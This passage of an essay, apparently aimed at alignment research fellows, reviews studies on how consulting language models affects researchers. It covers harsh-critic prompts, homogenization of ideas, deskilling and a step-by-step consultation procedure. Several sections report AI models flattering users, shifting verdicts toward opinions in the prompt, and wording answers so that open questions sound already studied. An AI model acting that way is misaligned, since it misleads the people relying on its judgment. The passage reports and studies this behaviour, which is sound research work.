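An unusual verdict from either of the first two models would be more informative. If the harsh critic found no serious flaw in an idea, the chance that the idea was good would rise to 38%, but the critic would give that verdict on only 26 ideas in 1,000.

The calculation applies only to the verdict. The fellow can still check the harsh critic's specific objections, no matter how many other ideas it has rejected, but she shouldn't abandon the project just because the review was harsh.

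She could estimate the real rates by trying her prompt on old proposals that she knows turned out well or badly. If the model responds harshly to all of them, a harsh response to the new one is little evidence that it's bad. No one seems to have published such rates for any of the popular harsh prompts.

### Do people notice, and do they mind?

Naveed and Fain also tested how people respond to flattery. They set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to be accurate, one left at its default, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right on 82% of questions, the default on 60% and the strongly sycophantic version on 9%.

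Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version lowest. On five-point scales, its average rating was 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default. Ratings of the default and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, so people gave no sign of noticing that some of these three agreed much more readily than others.

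Another 198 people wrote emails and revised them with the model's feedback. Those with the accurate version made more additions than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails were about equally good in all four groups. That may partly be because the emails were complaints about a noisy neighbour, which don't need much expert criticism. The instructions changed the models' manner as well as their accuracy, so people may have objected to how the accurate version disagreed with them rather than to the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could fix much of the problem by improving how the model expresses disagreement.

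People also preferred a sycophantic assistant when they could compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with a third in an even split. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This means many of them weren't mistaking feeling understood for getting useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it was the most objective.

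None of these studies involved researchers asking about their own ideas. Researchers are more used to criticism and may have more reason to want it, but they also care more about their projects than most people do about a four-day week. A fellow who tries two models and keeps the one whose feedback she finds more satisfying relies on the same kind of evidence that led OpenAI to release the GPT-4o update.

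## Does consulting the same models make researchers' ideas and taste more alike?

A flattering model shifts its feedback towards what each researcher already believes, so it can reassure two researchers with opposite views. A frank model may instead give everyone the same advice. If everyone in a field consults it, the field could suffer homogenization, a loss of variety in ideas or judgments among people who use the same tools.

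This worry combines three claims: that one model gives similar answers repeatedly, that different models resemble each other, and that people who use models become more alike. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. For instance, researchers might ignore a repetitive model, or their projects might differ so much that the same advice leads them to different ideas.

### A model repeats itself

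Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had an AI system write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, including safety. To find duplicates, they turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated texts, and counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates.

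Someone who saw just a few of the ideas wouldn't notice the repetition. In blind reviews, researchers gave the system's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for human experts' ideas. But if 100 fellows each asked the same model for 40 ideas on one topic, the 4,000 ideas would, at this rate, include only about 200 different ones, or two per fellow.

The count is rough. A new idea is more likely to resemble an earlier one as a list grows, even if a person writes the list. Si and colleagues didn't ask people for 4,000 ideas. The system is also more than two years old.

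### Different models resemble each other

Switching models may add little variety, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

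These numbers are less alarming than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the only comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs under one of the settings Jiang and colleagues tried. So the models do repeat each other's ideas, but their answers pass 0.8 only two or three times as often as answers with different ideas do.

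Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river metaphor goes back to Heraclitus, so the models may just be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that models had written most of them.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that AI-generated research ideas were more alike than human papers. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five models and five ways of prompting and organising them. Each idea started from five related papers. The average distance between two ideas in the same area (one minus their similarity) was 0.554, which is 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart, so mixing models closed less than half of the gap with human papers. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model, produced the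 least varied ideas, with an average distance of 0.518.

Part of this gap may come from the study's design, because an idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them. The human papers in the comparison were those same starting papers, which had no such constraint.

### Three model reviewers are worth about two

Different models' criticisms of a paper also overlap more than human reviewers' do. In the study of Nature-family papers, Kim and colleagues paired each reviewer's criticisms with those of every other reviewer of the same paper, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs from two different models and 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers.

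Some of that difference comes from the length of the reviews. The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, while the models' averaged 4.2 because the prompt allowed at most five. If two reviewers each make *n* criticisms and share *k* of them, *k* out of *n*² pairs match. This rate falls as reviews get longer, even if the shared proportion, *k*/*n*, stays the same. The averages imply about 3.7 matches between two models' reviews of 4.2 criticisms each, or 88%, and about 2.6 matches between two people's reviews of 8.8 each, or 30%. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because one criticism can match several others. By this estimate, models overlap about three times as much as people, rather than six.

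The human figure is also uncertain. GPT-5.4 sometimes labeled different criticisms as the same, and correcting for this cut the human rate from 6.0% to 3.4% but left the models' rate almost unchanged. However, Kim and colleagues estimated the correction without checking any pairs of human criticisms. Without the correction, the models' overlap per criticism would be only about 1.6 times the human overlap.

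The format probably exaggerates the difference too. All three models had the same instructions, which asked only for major problems and listed six criteria. The people wrote freely and included small points that nobody else would bother to raise. Two people who each had to name their five most serious objections would probably agree more often, so I trust the direction of the result but not its size.

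Another of the study's results doesn't depend on comparing long reviews with short ones. On average, one model raised 27% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made. If the three models had been independent, together they would have raised 61% (1 − 0.73³). They raised 46%, about what two independent models would. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because certain problems are obvious to every reader. A fellow who consults three models will still find more flaws than with one, but fewer than she might expect.

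Treating the models' agreement as a vote is riskier. Suppose each of three models wrongly flags 20% of sound experiments as flawed. If their mistakes were independent, all three would flag the same sound experiment only 0.8% of the time, and their agreement would be strong evidence of a flaw. But suppose three quarters of those mistakes come from a shared bias, such as flagging experiments for lacking a baseline where none exists. Then all three would flag at least 15% of sound experiments, and the fellow might abandon a good one because they agreed.

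### Do the people who use them converge?

The most direct evidence comes from story writing. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment that gave some writers story ideas from a language model and others none. In 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories, 600 readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more alike. In the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, the researchers warn that writers who see their stories do better have an incentive to use AI again, which could reduce variety further.

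Research differs from the experiment in that a fellow will spend months on her idea and has to defend it to a mentor, so she has more reason to change or reject what a model suggests. The experiment also measured what people wrote with help, and didn't test whether they would write more alike afterwards without it.

For scientists, the evidence is observational and seems to conflict. Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million natural science papers and identified 310,957 that used AI methods (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). Batches of AI papers covered a region of embedding space 4.63% narrower than batches of non-AI papers did. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

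This study provides little evidence about chatbots. It covers 1980 to 2025, so most of the AI in it is older machine learning for analysing data, and it leaves out computer science. AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data, which is a different mechanism from many people getting the same advice. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Two studies focusing on the years since ChatGPT came out found little sign of narrowing. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. The average number of fields they published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. In the major fields, papers also spread more evenly over topics, so scientists weren't all moving to the same new topics. Scientists whose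 prose showed more signs of AI use explored more, but they had already done so before 2023, so AI may not be the reason.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It seemed to fall in the health and life sciences after 2022, but much of the decline disappeared when the team removed 105 boilerplate phrases, such as those used in licensing statements. Variety did fall in computer science, but the trend began long before 2022, as researchers concentrated on deep learning.

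These findings can all be true, because papers that use AI methods can cluster while science as a whole spreads out. But the two newer studies could easily miss a change in alignment research. A project that someone chose with a chatbot's help in 2025 may not be published yet, and a few hundred researchers becoming more alike would hardly affect the average for a whole discipline.

### Variety of taste

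These studies measure variety in what people and models write. People's taste, meaning what they think is worth doing, can vary independently of what they write. For example, two fellows could come up with different projects and still rank any list of proposals the same way.

Using a model as a judge may affect taste more than using it as a source of ideas. Suppose 50 fellows each think of five projects without help, then keep whichever one a model rates highest. Their 250 ideas may be as varied as ever, but the 50 they keep will share whatever features the model rates highly. Model reviewers tended to mark down papers about failures and risks, so a field that screened its projects this way might end up with fewer people looking for failures. After a year of this, the fellows' own taste might change, so that they no longer saw such projects as promising.

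None of these studies measured whether that happens. The closest evidence is a few one-time measurements of how much researchers disagree. Si and colleagues split their expert reviewers into two groups and checked whether one group's best and worst ideas were also the other's. The two groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The TASTE researchers agreed on 53% of pairs before discussion. Taste in these groups was either very varied or very noisy, and telling which would require asking the same people again later to see whether their preferences were stable.

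To detect convergence, an evaluator could have researchers rank proposals without a model, let some of them use one for six months, and then have everyone rank proposals again under the same conditions. More agreement among the users wouldn't necessarily be bad, because people also agree more as they learn. The evaluator would need some proposals with known outcomes to tell whether the users had learned or only become more alike.

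### Reasons to worry less

Alignment is a small field with few mentors, but the low agreement in TASTE suggests that this hasn't given everyone the same taste. The field may nonetheless already be fairly homogeneous, and computer science shows that researchers can converge without chatbots. A model trained on work from many other fields might even suggest something that no mentor would. But ten mentors with different blind spots cover a field better than one model that everybody consults.

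Critics sometimes agree because they are right. Every good critic should point out a missing essential control, for example. The three models in the Nature-family study together raised 59% of the human criticisms that scientists had given full marks, compared with 46% of all human criticisms, so the overlap was greater on the criticisms that scientists rated highest. Agreement was less useful for judging whether a model's criticism was correct, since 84% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had also raised were correct, compared with 82% of the rest, a difference that could be chance.

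Users may also be able to restore some variety with their prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model it was a poet who avoided clichés. The answers' embeddings became clearly more varied. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ones less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Much of the new variety may have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

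Telling a model to be original doesn't seem to be enough to make its ideas varied. The set-up that asked for ideas that were "very innovative and unlike anything seen before" produced the narrowest range of the five that Tang and Yang tested. The set-up with the widest range chose the problem, the method and the experiment in separate steps, and its average distance of 0.570 was still below the human figure of 0.599.

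Changing what the model reads looks more promising. Tang and Yang found that the model's ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did (0.322 against 0.410). That is a weakness for exploration, but it also suggests that fellows who supply different papers will get different ideas. The study didn't test this as a remedy. By the same reasoning, a ready-made context file like those Nanda shares could make advice more uniform if everyone uses the default.

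Developers can also train models to produce more varied ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) measured how evenly a small model's ideas were spread across seven kinds of research approach, with 1 meaning an even spread. Training raised the score from 0.738 to 0.943. Such a model could help keep fellows' ideas varied, but fellows who used it to choose between projects would still share its taste.

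### What lost variety could cost in alignment

Convergence does less harm in a field where researchers can quickly tell good approaches from bad ones. In alignment, nobody knows which approach will work and the available tests are only proxies, so a shared mistake could last for years. Hao and colleagues describe the general danger as getting stuck on a local maximum, an explanation that is better than similar ones but worse than one nobody is looking for.

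Suppose ten teams choose among ten approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of working. Either all the teams choose at random, or five choose at random and the other five take the same advice from a model, where that advice is no better than a random pick. The table shows the chance that at least one team picks an approach that works.

| Teams needed to develop an approach | All ten choose at random | Five take the same advice |
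|---|---|---|
| One | 49% | 39% |
| Three | 7% | 11% |

If one team is enough, the shared advice lowers the field's chance of success by ten percentage points. The advice would help only if the approach the model recommended had at least a 43% chance of working, more than four times that of any other. Nothing in the TASTE results suggests that models can choose that well.

But if an approach needs three teams, the shared advice helps even though it is arbitrary, because teams that scatter mostly waste their effort and the advice brings some of them together. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work also makes results easier to replicate and extend. Variety has no value if it consists of bad ideas, so a model that talks novices out of known dead ends would improve the field even as it narrowed it.

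Which case applies probably depends on the stage of the research. A four-month fellowship project is often a first look at an approach, which one person can usually manage. Turning a promising approach into a working safeguard will probably take many teams. So variety probably matters most when newcomers are choosing projects, which is also when they have the most reason to ask a model.

The narrowing researchers have measured so far is also much milder than if half the teams made the same choice. Tang and Yang's 7.5% is a difference in the average distance between ideas, and we can't infer from it how many approaches, if any, would go unexplored.

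## Does relying on a model weaken the judgment it is meant to train?

The fellow whose unaided score fell from 62 to 56 while her projects improved was invented. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens to real alignment researchers, or machine learning researchers of any kind.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives a reason such evidence is rare. Usage data cover huge numbers of people applying skills they already have, but don't show whether they are learning new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale at which people now use AI. The available evidence comes from programmers, school pupils, doctors, and chess and Go players, and how much of it applies to research depends on how similar their conditions are to those of researchers.

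### Fewer attempts or many more

If people learn judgment by making decisions and revising their thinking when they see the results, a model that decides first keeps them from making their own attempt. Suppose the fellow asks for the weakest point of the control proposal, and the model answers that the attacker gets all the session records at once. She sees that this is right and may feel she would have noticed it herself. But she never looked for the weak point, so she has no answer of her own to compare with the model's or revise.

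*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* gives a similar account of how doctors become competent, and distinguishes three kinds of harm. In deskilling, an experienced doctor's independent reasoning declines. In never-skilling, a trainee doesn't develop that reasoning because the software did it for her when she should have been learning. In mis-skilling, doctors absorb the software's errors. A fellow has little research judgment to lose yet, so never-skilling and mis-skilling are probably the bigger risks for her.

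One argument for relying on a model is that it offers far more practice than any mentor can. The fellow might cover two or three ideas in a weekly hour with a mentor, but with a model she could judge ten old proposals in a morning and get an objection to each verdict within seconds. If skill grows with the number of attempts that get a response, she might learn more from a mediocre model that is always available than from an excellent mentor she seldom sees.

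### Programmers learning a new library

Of the skills researchers have tested, programming is the closest to experimental alignment work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study Shen did as an Anthropic fellow, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 Python programmers to work with or without a GPT-4o assistant. All were new to Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

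The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug. Fixing errors also took time, and four of the 26 ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with the assistant completed it.

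Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
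| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the differences may reflect who they were rather than what they did. Still, the four who kept asking the assistant to check their code were the slowest and learned the least, which is a warning for researchers. A fellow who pastes in her proposal, repairs whatever the model flags and pastes it in again works in much the same way. The seven who asked only conceptual questions scored about as well as the average programmer without an assistant.

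The quiz came right after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict longer-term skill. The pilot studies also revealed a practical difficulty in testing unaided judgment. In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after firmer warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

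### Hints and answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger randomized trials on simpler skills. In one, they analysed results from 585 online participants who practised fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had practised with GPT-5 solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for those who had practised without it.

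The team's first trial had found a much larger gap, 57% versus 74%. The smaller gap is more trustworthy because the first trial excluded people who did badly during practice, and weak participants with GPT-5 could get past that filter by copying answers.

In the later trial, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they went on to solve 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. It would be easy to conclude that hints are safe. But the people who had GPT-5 available and said they hadn't used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, although neither group had practised with AI. The people who ignored the sidebar were probably better at fractions or more determined, and the hint-seekers may have differed from the answer-seekers in the same way. (The groups did equally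 well on a pretest, but it had only three easy problems.)

Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) by assigning the kind of help at random. Nearly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, or without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study took place at a large high school in Turkey, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms.

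During practice, the chatbot raised pupils' grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the pupils later took a test without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that the tutor's users did no better than pupils who had practised on their own. The tutor prevented most of the harm, but the higher grades in practice led to no extra learning. A mentor who sees a fellow's proposals improve sharply once she starts using a model should not assume that her judgment has improved too.

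The pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Adults may be somewhat better at judging this, since Shen and Tamkin's unassisted programmers reported learning more than the assisted ones, and they had.

A fellow with a subscription pays almost nothing for one more question, which may make the problem worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

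Knowledge workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI, according to Shen and Tamkin's summary. This self-reported evidence is much weaker than a trial, because a survey can't measure how well someone would do alone. People can also put less effort into a task because a tool has taken over the dull part.

### Doctors after the software is switched off

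The trials above lasted minutes or weeks and mostly involved people learning or practising basic skills. Some evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% of those after.

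This study is observational, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many procedures in the second period. The patients also differed somewhat, although the drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

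In the same study, the clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with the AI, also below the 28.4% that doctors found without it before it was introduced. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, but the rate would also have fallen if later patients had fewer adenomas or if busier doctors hurried.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The team planned the comparison in advance but didn't randomize it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

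| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The inexperienced ones found more polyps while the AI was on, but afterwards they did no better than at the start, once the team adjusted for differences between patients. They had worked for months with a tool that pointed out polyps they would have missed, and apparently didn't learn to spot such polyps themselves. Some of these doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

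*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling. Experts may well lose skill over several years of using AI, but nobody has shown that they lose it within months.

### Chess and Go players who improved

Chess players lacked good training partners long before alignment researchers did. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied what happened when chess computers came on the market in the 1970s and 1980s. Because the computers spread at different times, the study could compare players who had access with players who didn't yet. The data cover more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. The evidence is observational, but the natural comparison is unusually good.

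Players with access to the computers improved because the machines stood in for scarce human partners. But people make mistakes that computers don't, so players who trained against computers didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

Chess computers of that era were far weaker than today's programs, and a strong player could beat them, but they still helped. The player chose every move herself, could play another game whenever she liked, and learned from the result on the board. If the computer played a bad move, she could exploit it and win. The computer's evaluation didn't matter because the rules of chess determined the result.

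Go players had a much stronger teacher. A program beat the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a strong free program became available in early 2017. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

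Go players outside the Korean army improved significantly, while those in the army, who had no access to the new program, did not. That makes it harder to argue that players were getting better anyway.

Players could in principle have got these results by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that players made more novel moves after the programs appeared, and that this novelty was associated with better decisions. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, they argue that the programs improved people's reasoning. That seems plausible, because a memorised sequence stops being useful as soon as the opponent plays something else.

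Games may be a special case, though. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (August 2026) describes games as a still rare example of people changing how they solve problems because of what a machine discovered.

### A tutor with the answers in advance

The best evidence that a language model can teach comes from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, had 194 students study one topic in class and another with an AI tutor, in a randomly assigned order. The students learned more with the tutor, in less time. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback instead of listening to a lecture.

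The tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, according to KQED. Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. The course staff had already worked out what was right, so the tutor didn't have to. No such notes exist for a project that nobody has carried out.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem most likely to matter.

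| Case | Design | Who tried first | Was the machine reliable? | Was feedback true and quick? | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers learning Trio | Randomized | Often the machine | Mostly | Yes, code runs or fails | Worse |
| Fractions with GPT-5 | Randomized | Usually the machine | Yes, it had the solutions | Yes | Worse |
| School maths, chatbot | Randomized | Often the machine | Not always | Quick, not always true | Worse |
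| School maths, tutor | Randomized | The pupil, with hints | More than the chatbot | Yes | About the same |
| Colonoscopy | Observational | Both at once | Not clearly better than experts | Seldom for missed growths | Mixed |
| Early chess computers | Observational | The player | No | Yes, from the game | Better |
| Modern Go programs | Observational | Player or program | Yes | Yes | Better |
| Physics tutor | Randomized | The student | Yes, with prepared notes | Yes | Better than after a class |

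A reliable machine doesn't seem to be enough to train judgment. GPT-5 had the correct solution to every fraction problem, yet people who practised with it did worse when working alone. Reliability isn't essential either, since early chess computers helped players despite being unreliable. A better model may therefore improve the fellow's proposals without improving her judgment.

The evidence is strongest that it matters whether the learner or the model tries a problem first, because the Turkish experiment varied this at random. But its tutor and chatbot also differed in other ways, and the tutor avoided harm but did not improve learning. All the clear gains came when learners also got feedback they could trust.

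Chess and Go players have another advantage: they regularly compete without a program's help, so a player who had only learned to lean on one would start losing and notice the problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that competing unaided matters in programming too. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI. A practice pattern that the paper links to AI use was associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among users who had reached two major student competitions that prohibit AI. Perhaps those competitions select people who use AI alongside their own practice rather than in place of it. The data are observational, so the competitors may also have differed in talent or motivation.

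### Where alignment research falls

The fellow decides whether to try first, before asking the model. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which concerns social science, contrasts two researchers. One has a model suggest five questions and picks the most interesting, while the other accepts the first suggestion. The researcher who picks from five still practises choosing questions, but not coming up with them. If she also asks the model to rank the five, she practises very little.

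Language models are much less reliable at judging research than chess programs are at judging positions. A modern chess program beats every human player and seldom misjudges a position badly. The best model on TASTE agreed with experienced researchers on only 60% of pairs.

Feedback can also mislead when the model's underlying assessment is sound. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. The other answers made open questions sound partly studied, or overstated what related papers had established. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their answers differed more from their judgments.

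A fellow who took such answers at face value for six months might learn to see good open problems as already taken. Checking the cited papers separately and building the answer from those checks raised Astra's rate of clear reporting to 95%, so she could fix this fault, but only if she knew about it.

Can a large amount of feedback make up for its mediocre quality? Suppose the fellow wants to test a rule of thumb, such as preferring projects that teach something whatever the result, and the rule picks the better of two proposals 70% of the time. If she could check it against true outcomes, she would need about 50 pairs of proposals to have a good chance of seeing that it beats guessing.

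Unreliable verdicts make the pattern harder to detect. If a judge is right with probability *q*, and its mistakes are unrelated to the rule, the rule will match its verdicts in 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) of pairs. That is 61% for a researcher who is right 77% of the time, and 54% for a model that is right 60% of the time. Halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of pairs she needs, so she would need about 170 of the researcher's verdicts or 1,200 of the model's.

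A model can judge 1,200 pairs for a researcher in an afternoon, while no mentor will judge 170. So the argument for more practice can hold even if the model judges poorly, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the rule the researcher is testing.

The rule could also be to prefer whichever proposal answers its motivating question more directly. The models in TASTE leaned towards such proposals even where researchers preferred the alternative. The fellow would see her rule confirmed repeatedly, and after 1,200 verdicts she would be sure of it even though it is false. This mis-skilling gets worse with more practice.

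Forecasting small experiments is most like chess, because the result soon shows who was right, and choosing a project is least like it. Criticism and draft review are in between, because the fellow can quickly check a claim about her code or statistics, but not a claim that her paper's topic is unimportant.

Alignment research also has no equivalent of a tournament. Fellows prepare their proposals with whatever tools they like, so a decline in their unaided judgment could go unnoticed for years.

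### Will unaided judgment still matter?

Some people would say that any loss of judgment won't matter for long. Wen and colleagues argue that models can acquire research intuition by reading countless papers and experimental results, which is more efficient than developing it through experience, as people do. If they are right, researchers may eventually have little reason to choose projects without a model.

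A simple calculation can support this view. Suppose a future model picks the better proposal 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of those of a researcher who is right 77% of the time. By the formula used earlier for disagreements, she would be right in only 27% of the cases where they disagree. She should therefore defer to the model whenever they disagree, so her own choice would add nothing to the decision.

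But someone first has to establish that the model is right 90% of the time. For a chess program, that takes a few matches. For research proposals, TASTE had to judge the model's answers against researchers' preferences, which stops working if the researchers learned those preferences from models.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of pairs and a researcher, judging independently, is right on 77%. They agree on about 55% of pairs, so the model scores 55% on a test that uses her choices as the answer key. Now suppose she has absorbed the model's taste and picks whatever it would pick on half of all pairs, while still judging the rest independently. Her accuracy falls to about 69%, but she and the model agree on 78% of pairs. The model's score has risen by 22 points without any change in the model, so the field would have more reason to trust it while researchers were becoming less able to check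 it.

Some ways of assessing a model don't require taste. A hospital manager can identify a good surgeon from patients' outcomes without being able to operate, and a funder could compare the results of projects that a model recommended with those of projects it advised against. This would work well for research that produces measurable results quickly. In alignment, the outcome that matters most may come too late to help assess the model. It is also awkward to rely on a model's advice about alignment, since many of the projects aim to find out whether models can be trusted.

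Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying for the same reason, because programmers need debugging skills to catch a model's mistakes. If research judgment weakens in the same way, people could lose the ability to check a model's advice before the advice is good enough to use without checking.

A fellow who expects models to overtake her within a few years might still sensibly spend less time developing taste and more time learning to run experiments well. Many people can do this without harming the field, provided that enough others keep making their own choices to test the models against.

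## How can a session be run so that it trains the researcher?

To train her judgment, the fellow has to judge an idea herself before she sees the model's judgment, and then find out how good hers was. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for this with research ideas. The one below takes two or three hours, so it suits decisions about work that will take weeks.

### Seven steps

1. Before opening the model, write down a verdict on the idea, the main objections to it and a forecast of the result, with a probability. Mark anything that is a guess. Without these notes, the fellow can't tell afterwards which objections she would have found alone. The step has failed if her notes would fit any outcome.

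2. Put the idea to the model as a neutral question, without saying whose it is or what she thinks of it, because models lean towards opinions they find in the prompt. To test the answer, she can ask again in a fresh conversation with one hopeful sentence added. If the verdict changes, it deserves little weight.

3. Ask the model to compare the idea with a rival, then ask again with the order reversed. A rival gives the model something more definite to judge than whether an idea is "good". The fellow can ignore any preference that flips, which is also the rule in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of models' taste with 502 two-way choices.

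4. Ask at least two models for the five most serious problems, and ask each one twice. Models overlap a good deal, so the second will add less than the first did. If a new list contains nothing new, it is time to stop.

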